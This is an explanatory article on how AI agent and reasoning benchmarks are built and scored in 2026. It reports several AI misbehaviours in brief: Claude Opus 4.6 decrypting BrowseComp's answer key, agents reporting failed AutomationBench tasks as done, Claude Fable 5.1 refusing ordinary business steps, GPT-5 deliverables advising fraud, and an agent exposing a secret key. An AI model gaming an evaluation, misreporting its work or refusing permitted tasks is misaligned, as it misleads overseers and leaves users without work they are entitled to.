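OpenAI's table gives no BrowseComp scores for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 1.1 points on BrowseComp, or about 14 questions, but by more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. BrowseComp can still be used to identify a weak search agent, but it is no longer much help in determining which of the leading models searches best.

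### Why live-web results are hard to repeat

Two testers can get different BrowseComp scores with the same model and questions, because neither controls the web or the search engine. OpenRouter measured the search engine's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the service that handled its searches. All the scores below come from runs that allowed up to 25 rounds.

| Model | Perplexity | Parallel | Exa |
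|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 56.0% | 68.4% |

In *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, an OpenRouter article, Patel calculated that changing the search engine moved a model's score by 10 points on average. Each gap between the top three models in OpenAI's table is less than a tenth of that. The engines also work better with some models than with others. For example, the search engine Parallel ranked second with Claude Opus 5 but a distant last with GPT-5.6 Luna.

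Some of OpenRouter's runs covered only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The scores are also lower than those developers publish at launch because OpenRouter's agents could read only excerpts from the search results. Most agents that developers test can open whole pages and run code.

Repeating a run later can also change the result. Patel lists 88.8% for Claude Opus 5 with Parallel, while OpenRouter's snapshot of 21 November lists 86.3% for the same combination. Different questions, an update to the search engine or changes on the web could each explain the drop.

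Web pages disappear, change or block automated visitors, so a question that was answerable in April 2025 may not be a year later. Questions can also become easier. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers leak onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where agents can come across them during a test. Claude Opus 4.6 also decrypted the benchmark's answers in some runs.

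Testers try to block pages that contain leaked answers, but they can miss some. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a multi-agent BrowseComp score from 86.81% to 86.57% after it found 11 more questions with unintended solutions, using an improved check. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still solved eight. The correction was small, but it shows that a BrowseComp score depends partly on which sites the tester blocks.

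### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Every agent searches the same collection, and testers can change either the model or the search engine while keeping the other the same.

The collection was built by giving OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question and its answer and telling it to find pages that supported every clue. One question asks for the title of a paper about food and culture by three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a doctorate. Its supporting documents are web pages about two of the authors and the abstract of their paper, which is on the science of bread.

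The researchers dropped 137 of the 1,266 questions because they could not download at least one of the pages that o3 cited. Some of those pages could not be copied automatically, and o3 had invented the addresses of others. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the documents were enough to answer the remaining questions, and looked for better documents where they were not. After this check, 830 questions were left.

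A collection containing only useful documents would be too easy to search, so the researchers had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages Google returned for them. Many of these pages match part of a question without leading to the answer.

The models were tested with several retrievers, the programs that choose which documents to return for a query. BM25, a basic one, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that can also match texts that express the same idea in different words. Each search returned the first few hundred words of each of five documents.

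| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 |
| Search-R1 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |

With the better retriever, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher and needed slightly fewer searches. On the live web, a tester could easily have mistaken this gain for an improvement in the model. Search-R1, a small open model trained to use search, scored 3.86% with BM25. It made fewer than two searches per question, and even the better retriever raised its score to only about 10%.

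Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It scored 93.5%, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for them with the better retriever. GPT-4.1 could nearly always combine the clues once it had the documents, so most of its failures when it had to search came from not finding the right ones.

A fixed collection makes a test repeatable but less realistic. BrowseComp-Plus contains only text, so it leaves out interactive pages and video, and its collection is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the surviving questions may favour models that search in a similar way.

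Later versions use much larger collections. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on BrowseComp-style questions with about six million Wikipedia articles, and on another set with 553 million web documents. According to Epoch AI, Deep Research Bench uses a system called RetroSearch to give agents pages from a stored copy of the web.

Developers use both approaches. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for the smaller models and BrowseComp scores for the largest one and its leading competitors. It warns that the BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable because the harness differed between models.

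### Searching or remembering

GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp. A model could also answer some questions from general knowledge, even if it had never seen them.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares how much memory and search contribute to several models' scores on BrowseComp. Without tools, the open model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and tools raised this to 73.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%. Search therefore added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's, although their final scores are about three points apart.

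The researchers then took the BrowseComp-Plus collection, removed every document that supported an answer, and let the agents search the rest to see what happens when a search can't succeed. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it, and the other five models also did worse with search than without. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer and use search mainly to confirm it. That explanation is plausible, but the test also penalises caution, because an agent that withholds a correct guess for lack of evidence gets no credit.

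One benchmark was designed to make memory less useful. Each of its 335 new questions depends on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. No model answered more than 2% of them correctly without tools. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a BrowseComp sample, so the new ones don't seem to be harder to research.

The models did much worse on the new questions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on BrowseComp but only 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, which was still the highest LiveBrowseComp score of the 11 models tested. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, below DeepSeek v3.2, which fell from 51.4% to 37.6%. LiveBrowseComp's advantage over older benchmarks won't last, because its 90-day-old facts will eventually enter the training data of newer models.

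### Grading a list

Many real searches have more than one answer. Someone may need every clinical trial of a certain kind, and the agent has to decide when its list is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at Google, tests this with 900 questions. Some have a single answer and others have several, and each refers to a fixed date or source so that the correct answer stays the same.

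They score a list with three quantities:

- Precision is the share of the submitted items that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent submitted.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes a run in which an agent was asked which universities appear in three different rankings for 2021. The correct answer is Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The agent named only Harvard and Yale, so its precision was 100%, its recall 40% and its F1 57%. A list of ten universities that included all five would have had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. F1 penalises wrong answers, but a long list that contains some can still score higher than a short, accurate one.

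Gupta and colleagues rank models by average F1 and also report the share of answers that are fully correct. OpenRouter uses only the stricter second measure, so both of these lists would score zero. Claude Opus 5 with the Parallel search engine scored highest in its tests, at 77.0% (574 of 745 questions). GPT-5.6 Sol, also with Parallel, scored 73.6% on all 900 questions.

WideSearch is stricter still, because the agent must fill in a table and get every cell right to solve a task. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* page describes 200 of these tasks, such as listing every launch of a family of rockets with its date and outcome. Perplexity's new benchmark, WANDR, has 500 tasks in which the agent must collect many items with supporting evidence, according to GMagazine.

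### Grading a report

Long research reports are harder to grade. Two polished, confident reports can reach different conclusions, as Harvard points out in a summary of DRACO, a benchmark that Perplexity developed with a Harvard researcher. Graders mostly use rubrics or a model judge, and the benchmarks have different criteria for a good report.

ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks and more than 2,500 requirements written by experts. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), which uses it to test a training method, a model judge checks each requirement, and the score is the weight of the requirements met divided by the total weight, as in FrontierCode. But some requirements describe faults and have negative weights, which are subtracted from a report's points if it has the fault and are left out of the total. Suppose a rubric has positive weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a weight of −4 for recommending a withdrawn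 drug. A report that earns the 5 and the 3 but recommends the drug scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%.

*Dr.Credit* also uses DeepResearchBench, where a model judge scores 100 reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they follow the instructions. None of these criteria requires checking a report's facts against its sources. DRACO covers this more directly. Its graders assess factual accuracy, completeness, objectivity and citation quality, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

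*DRBench Pro* (October 2026) measures how much of a subject a report covers. Its developers use Wikipedia to build a tree of connected facts for each of 144 research questions, and turn the connections into 44,102 requirements, about 300 per question. The breadth score measures how many of the main branches the report covers, and the depth score measures how far it follows them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report with 80% breadth and 40% depth scores about 57%.

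The best of the 16 agents tested reached 57.04% overall. The model judge's decisions agreed closely with those of human graders. But a report could lose points for leaving out minor facts to keep its argument clear, or for relying on important findings missing from Wikipedia.

These benchmarks have not yet replaced BrowseComp. OpenAI's September launch table includes BrowseComp but none of the list or report benchmarks described here. The October version of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* also includes none of them. OpenRouter runs BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA, WideSearch and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that agents can use web search to answer.

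## How are office tasks turned into a score?

Office work usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or an updated record, and two good versions of the same document can look different. Benchmarks handle this in several ways. OpenAI's GDPval has professionals choose between an agent's work and a human expert's. AA-Briefcase combines a rubric with comparisons between models. AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0 check the state of the software after the agent stops.

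### GDPval's tasks and graders

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

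Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional produced. Deliverables include slide decks, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and videos. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at seven hours of expert work, based on times that the professionals reported and other experts checked. Their detailed tables give higher averages, 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public tasks. A few very long tasks raise these averages, and the medians are four hours for the full set and five for the public tasks.

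An expert from the same occupation grades a task by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more deliverables without being told who made them. A comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected three deliverables from each model for each public task and had three experts judge each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could still sometimes guess the source, because Grok's output occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

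### Counting wins and ties

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work. Many reports add ties to wins, which can change the headline score and even which of two models ranks higher. The counts in this example are invented.

| 100 comparisons with a professional's work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 45 | 38 |
| Ties | 5 | 20 |
| Losses | 50 | 42 |
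| **Wins only** | 45% | 38% |
| **Wins plus ties** | 50% | 58% |
| **Wins plus half the ties** | 47.5% | 48% |

Model A beats the professional more often than Model B does, but it also loses more often. A company could truthfully announce either that Model B "matches or beats professionals 58% of the time" or that professionals beat Model B more often than it beats them.

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first of seven models. Experts rated its deliverable as good as or better than the human one in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the human one in the other 52.4%.

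A win rate below 50% can still be useful to an employer. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who has a model attempt the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone and w the win rate, the expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (R). GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, so its time (M) was under five minutes, and its win rate was 39%. Trying GPT-5 first and redoing the task when its output falls short would take about 360 minutes on average, which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. With these figures, a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the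 expert down.

### File formats and the automated grader

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The experts' comments suggest this is because Claude did well on layout and appearance but more often failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 was more accurate and lost mainly because of formatting. However, the tasks that call for plain text also tend to come from different occupations, so they differ from the others in more than file type.

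OpenAI reduced GPT-5's formatting faults with a general prompt that told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before handing them in. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. Win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI trained a model to predict which deliverable an expert would prefer. Its predictions matched the experts' choices 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small, but both figures are modest, since picking at random would match an expert half the time. OpenAI made the automated grader public for some of the tasks but still recommends grading by human experts.

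Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It replaces the experts with a panel of three model judges, which compare the work of two models and pick the one they prefer. Because GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, its results can't show whether any of them works as well as a professional.

### AA-Briefcase

GDPval's tasks are separate from one another, and each request contains most of what the agent needs to know. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Briefcase to be more like a job in progress. According to its *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the benchmark's 91 tasks, all private, belong to four multi-week projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. People who had worked at companies including Google and McKinsey built them over several months. The agent has to find what it needs among nearly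 2,000 source files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

The grading has three parts:

- **Rubric.** A model judge decides whether the work meets each written requirement, such as using the right evidence or reaching the right conclusion.
- **Analytical quality.** A judge compares two models' submissions and picks the one with the deeper and better supported analysis.
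- **Presentation.** A judge picks the submission that looks more professional.

The three judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge decides each rubric requirement, and it is the same judge for every model, so that all models face the same standard.

The rubric and the comparisons can favour different models. If one model meets 62% of the requirements in a plain report and another meets 58% in a more polished one, the second could still win most of the comparisons and finish with the higher combined rating. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, but Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation. Fable 5 inspected its finished pages 21 times per task before submitting and Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did.

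Claude Fable 5 met every rubric requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and no model met more than half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. The strongest models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the request, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

### What an Elo rating means

The main AA-Briefcase result is an Elo rating, a number calculated from the results of many head-to-head comparisons. Chess players use the same system. If model A has the rating R(A) and model B has R(B), the usual formula for A's expected win rate against B is:

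1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If A leads B by 400 points, A should win ten times for every win by B. A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%. A model rated 1,800 should beat one rated 1,785 about 52% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) is 0.522.

On 3 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. If the ratings use the usual 400-point scale, a model with a 15-point lead, the gap between each neighbouring pair here, should win about 52 of every 100 comparisons with the model below it. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so the ranges of neighbouring models overlap.

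The 52% should be taken less literally for AA-Briefcase than for chess, for two reasons. First, Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with a statistical model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes prefer the weaker submission. The stronger model's share of the judges' votes would therefore be a little closer to 50%. Second, to include the rubric in the rating, the company compares two models' rubric results and counts the model with the better results as the winner of a match, so some of the "matches" never took place.

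An Elo rating is also purely relative. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving GPT-5.5, at medium effort, a rating of 1,000. A rating of 1,800 is far above that, but a manager can't tell from it how often the work is good enough to use.

### AutomationBench

Zapier makes software that connects business applications, so that a new order in one program can trigger an email in another. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether agents can do this kind of work without step-by-step instructions. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

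Each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, spreadsheets and inboxes. The agent receives one message and can take up to 50 steps. It has one tool to look up how the applications work and another to send them commands. When the agent stops, a program checks the data it has left behind, regardless of what the agent reports about its work.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a sales task in which the agent must mark the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" as won and notify the right team. The task contains several traps:

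- The customer database has three companies with similar names, each with a platform deal.
- The deal is worth €120,000, but the notice must give the amount in dollars. A spreadsheet contains an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30.
- The customer used to be a "mid-market" account and is now an "enterprise" account, which changes who should get the notice.
- The rules for who gets the notice are in an email that the request doesn't point to. They also require a second notice if the customer has an urgent support case, and the only such case is filed under the parent company.

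The grader makes six checks. The right deal must be marked as won, two teams must receive emails that give the correct amount, $156,000, and three other teams must not receive the notice. The last three checks stop an agent from passing by emailing everyone. An agent that does everything else correctly but uses the old exchange rate would report $132,000 and fail the task.

Zapier's official score, unlike Artificial Analysis's, counts only tasks that pass every check. Many failures look like successes to the user because the agent reports the job as done. In one analysis, Zapier found that this happened in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Gemini.

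### OSWorld 2.0

AutomationBench agents send commands directly to the applications. In OSWorld 2.0, agents work at a simulated desktop, where they look at the screen and can click and type as a person would. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduces 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The lab built 31 working websites for the tasks, including a bank, an email service and a team chat. Agents also use ordinary programs for office work, music and design.

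In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an inbox with charges on a bank statement, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive while it is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Another language model, which is given a limited set of facts, plays the user.

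The grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, mostly with ordinary programs. Model judges determine about 12% of the total score, for example by checking whether an edited picture looks right. Each agent gets a partial score, which is the average credit it earns for checkpoints, and a completion rate, which is the share of tasks in which it meets all of them.

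The partial score and the completion rate can rank agents differently. In the lab's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a model is given more time to think. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, while its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. Epoch AI uses the completion rate in its chart of the benchmark.

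The completion rate is the more useful score for a customer who wants a finished expense claim, since someone has to find and fix whatever is missing from an incomplete one. The partial score, like FrontierSWE's, is more useful for telling unfinished attempts apart. XLANG Lab found that the agents handled clicks and typing well. Their more common mistakes were forgetting a condition in the instructions, missing new information or guessing when they should have asked. None of the models in that part of the analysis completed any task that takes a person more than about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

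### Agents' Last Exam and GDP.pdf

GDPval covers 44 occupations, but all of its official grading depends on scarce experts. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam* to cover more professions and have programs do most of the grading. The team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts, many of whom contributed projects they had already completed. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from law to manufacturing, and 150 of the tasks are public.

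Most of its graders first check a basic condition and then measure quality. For instance, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the grader measures how closely the finished surface would match the design. Sun and colleagues use model judges only where code can't grade the work, and ask them narrow yes-or-no questions.

The public tasks fall into three overlapping groups by difficulty and breadth. In the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result, with full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. It got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest group but on none of the 38 hardest tasks. Its average score on those 38 tasks was 11.2%, all from partial credit.

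GDP.pdf tests a smaller part of office work, answering professional questions about long documents. Its maker, Surge AI, produces training data and tests for AI developers. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement in the question's expert rubric (*GDP.pdf*, 2026). Artificial Analysis also runs the test, with 100 questions about 4,592 pages and a total of 1,275 requirements.

Its judge receives the answer and one requirement at a time, but never the document. A false statement that no requirement covers could therefore go unnoticed. Artificial Analysis also warns that its scores aren't comparable with Surge AI's, because Surge AI uses a different judge and sends the original PDF to the model's developer for processing, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself.

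In November 2026, Surge AI added a version for spreadsheets, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), with 70 requests about workbooks that contain 2.18 million filled cells in total. An answer fails some requirements if it leaves out an item or adds a wrong one, so these requirements don't reward padding the way an F1 score can. The judge for this test can open the workbook.

### Scores in late 2026

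The table shows the most recent top results for the tests that report a percentage. These tests all require the agent to meet every condition of a task.

| Benchmark | Earlier best | Latest best | Date of latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5 | 25 October |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 (June) | 38.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 October |
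| GDP.xlsx | – | 38.3%, Gemini 4 Argon | November |
| AutomationBench, all tasks | 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | – | – |
| AutomationBench, marketing | – | 68.0%, Gemini 4 Neon | 4 December |
| AutomationBench, human resources | – | 43.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 December |

The October figures come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which also lists scores for Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI supports OSWorld 2.0 as a research partner. The April figure for AutomationBench comes from Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*.

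Claude Opus 5's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 77.7%, up from 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June. The completion rate more than doubled over the same period. Completion can rise quickly once partial scores are high, because an agent that already meets most checkpoints needs only a few more to finish many tasks.

No developer leads on all of these tests. Anthropic's models hold the first three places on AA-Briefcase, but Zapier lists Google models first in five of AutomationBench's six areas. AA-Briefcase rewards long documents that judges find convincing, while AutomationBench rewards exact changes to records.

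Refusals also affect some results. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, with Claude Opus 5 taking over the steps it refused. Opus 5 took over on 260 of the 657 tasks, although the tasks are ordinary business work. Zapier leaves this combination out of its rankings by area.

### What these tests leave out

People often begin a task without knowing exactly what their manager wants. GDPval mostly leaves out this difficulty, because its requests explain the background and the expected result. To see how much that detail helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing information such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of GDPval and says it is working on more interactive tasks.

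The other benchmarks hide information in files and inboxes, which tests whether an agent can find it. Recognising that a request has two reasonable meanings and asking which one is right is a different skill. AutomationBench doesn't allow questions. Zapier compares its agent to a new employee who has to find things by looking, but a new employee could also ask a colleague. OSWorld 2.0 lets agents ask, but only six of its 108 tasks are designed to test this.

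Sun and colleagues reject open-ended projects such as "design a game with monsters" and prefer tasks such as rebuilding an existing game, because a program can grade the copy by comparing it with the original. Automatic grading is cheap and repeatable, but these tasks leave out the part of the job in which someone decides what to make.

GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and tasks that depend on confidential personal data, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. AA-Briefcase includes thousands of messages between colleagues, but the agent can only read them, so it can't persuade a reluctant manager or ask whether two departments have already settled a disagreement.

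Professionals usually show a draft to someone and improve it, but in GDPval and AA-Briefcase the grader judges the first submission. AA-Briefcase's projects last several weeks, yet an agent starts each task without its own earlier work. In later weeks it may receive a standard version of that work. Artificial Analysis does this so that every task can run independently. As a result, an agent's mistakes in week one don't carry over into later tasks.

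Leaving out revision can make agents look worse than they would be in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would adjust the request after a poor first attempt, so the second attempt would probably be better. Their formula for the time saved does not account for this improvement.

A win rate doesn't show how serious a model's mistakes are, because a slightly dull report and a dangerous recommendation can each count as one loss. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The new expert preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of the ratings, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but weaker". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, roughly 3% of all ratings, were for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

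Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, the catastrophic cases make up less than 2% of all its work. A company might accept that rate for marketing drafts but not for medical advice. OpenAI says its estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of these errors, which can be very high in some fields.

Some newer tests check for harmful actions. AutomationBench fails an agent that sends a message to the wrong team, and OSWorld 2.0 reports safety separately for some tasks. XLANG Lab describes an agent that successfully uploaded a project but also exposed a secret key stored in one of its files. Because the safety report doesn't affect the main score, an agent can do damage and still get full credit for a task.

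Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, use a stricter rule in their test of legal work. According to Artificial Analysis, the graders check each document against its sources, and one important invented fact makes the task's score zero even if the document meets every other requirement.

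## What do reasoning benchmarks add, and how much room is left in them?

An agent that fails an office task may have misread a file, used the wrong tool or reasoned badly, and its score rarely shows which. Reasoning benchmarks try to test reasoning alone. Most are also simple to run, because the model needs only a question. That helps explain why OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra still includes academic questions and abstract puzzles alongside coding and office work.

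"Reasoning" can mean recalling an answer from training data, deriving a new answer from known facts and methods, or learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. Question sets test a mixture of recall and derivation, and they test recall more when contamination has put their questions in the training data.

### Questions with known answers

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), two experts in the field had to answer each question correctly, and most non-experts had to get it wrong. The experts' agreement makes a wrong answer key less likely. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports that specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%. Guessing would give 25%.

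Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is made up of questions that leading models did badly on. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built it because older tests were quickly becoming saturated. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Scale AI accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance.

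One example question that Scale AI published is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in hummingbirds supports. A model must have learned this anatomy or look it up, since reasoning alone is unlikely to produce the number. Other questions require long derivations. The official instructions are to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, and a model judge compares the answer with the answer key.

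Developers report HLE scores both with and without tools. With tools such as web search, a model can look up the hummingbird's anatomy, so the score partly measures research skill. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% without tools in a test by Artificial Analysis, and 63.8% with tools in OpenAI's table. Tools may not explain the whole gap, because Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images.

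FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, written by mathematicians and mostly unpublished. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, are meant to resemble research. The program checks only the answer, so a model can get credit without being able to prove that its answer is correct. In 2025, the best models did well on competition problems with numerical answers but scored below 25% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders marked full proofs.

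CritPt tests research-level physics. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished challenges, which resemble a new researcher's first projects, and broke them into about 190 smaller steps. An answer may be a number, a formula or a Python function, and the benchmark's official server grades it. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at 70 of the challenges and averages the results.

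### Scores in late 2026

These scores come from OpenAI's September launch table. The two ARC-AGI tests in the last rows consist of abstract puzzles and games.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| HLE with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | 63.6% |
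| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | – | 30.2% |

GPQA Diamond has almost no room left. A score of 96.0% is about 190 correct answers out of 198, and all six models in OpenAI's full table score within about seven questions of each other.

FrontierMath Tier 4 still separated the older models, but GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum. OpenAI's table omits the number of problems, but 41 fits most of the scores. If there were 41, GPT-6 Astra solved 40, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Claude Opus 5 solved 30, so a later model could improve on GPT-6 Astra by only one problem.

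HLE appears to have far more room, but its top scores have hardly moved. AI Stats, which collects published results, lists 64.7% with tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost the same as the best score in September. Many questions in the remaining third may require obscure facts that models can't find, but some may be faulty. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that HLE has enough unreliable questions to distort comparisons between models.

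The highest score Artificial Analysis lists for the original version of CritPt is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.2 led an earlier round of tests with 11.6%.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 uses small games instead of questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built 135 of them and describes the design in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration, uses 55 unpublished games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for a competition.

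On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click a cell or undo the last move. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player is told to win but has to discover what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas almost everyone has, for example that objects persist, things fall and some shapes are inside others. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an introduction easy enough that random moves can occasionally win it, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

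ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no training. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

### From actions to a score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people needed. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

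For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. If h is this human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. This version of the formula comes from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. The technical report prints the square outside the bracket, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text states a maximum of 115%.

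Suppose five people complete a level in 22, 26, 30, 41 and 58 actions. The baseline is 30, and an agent would score as follows:

| Agent's actions | (30 / a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
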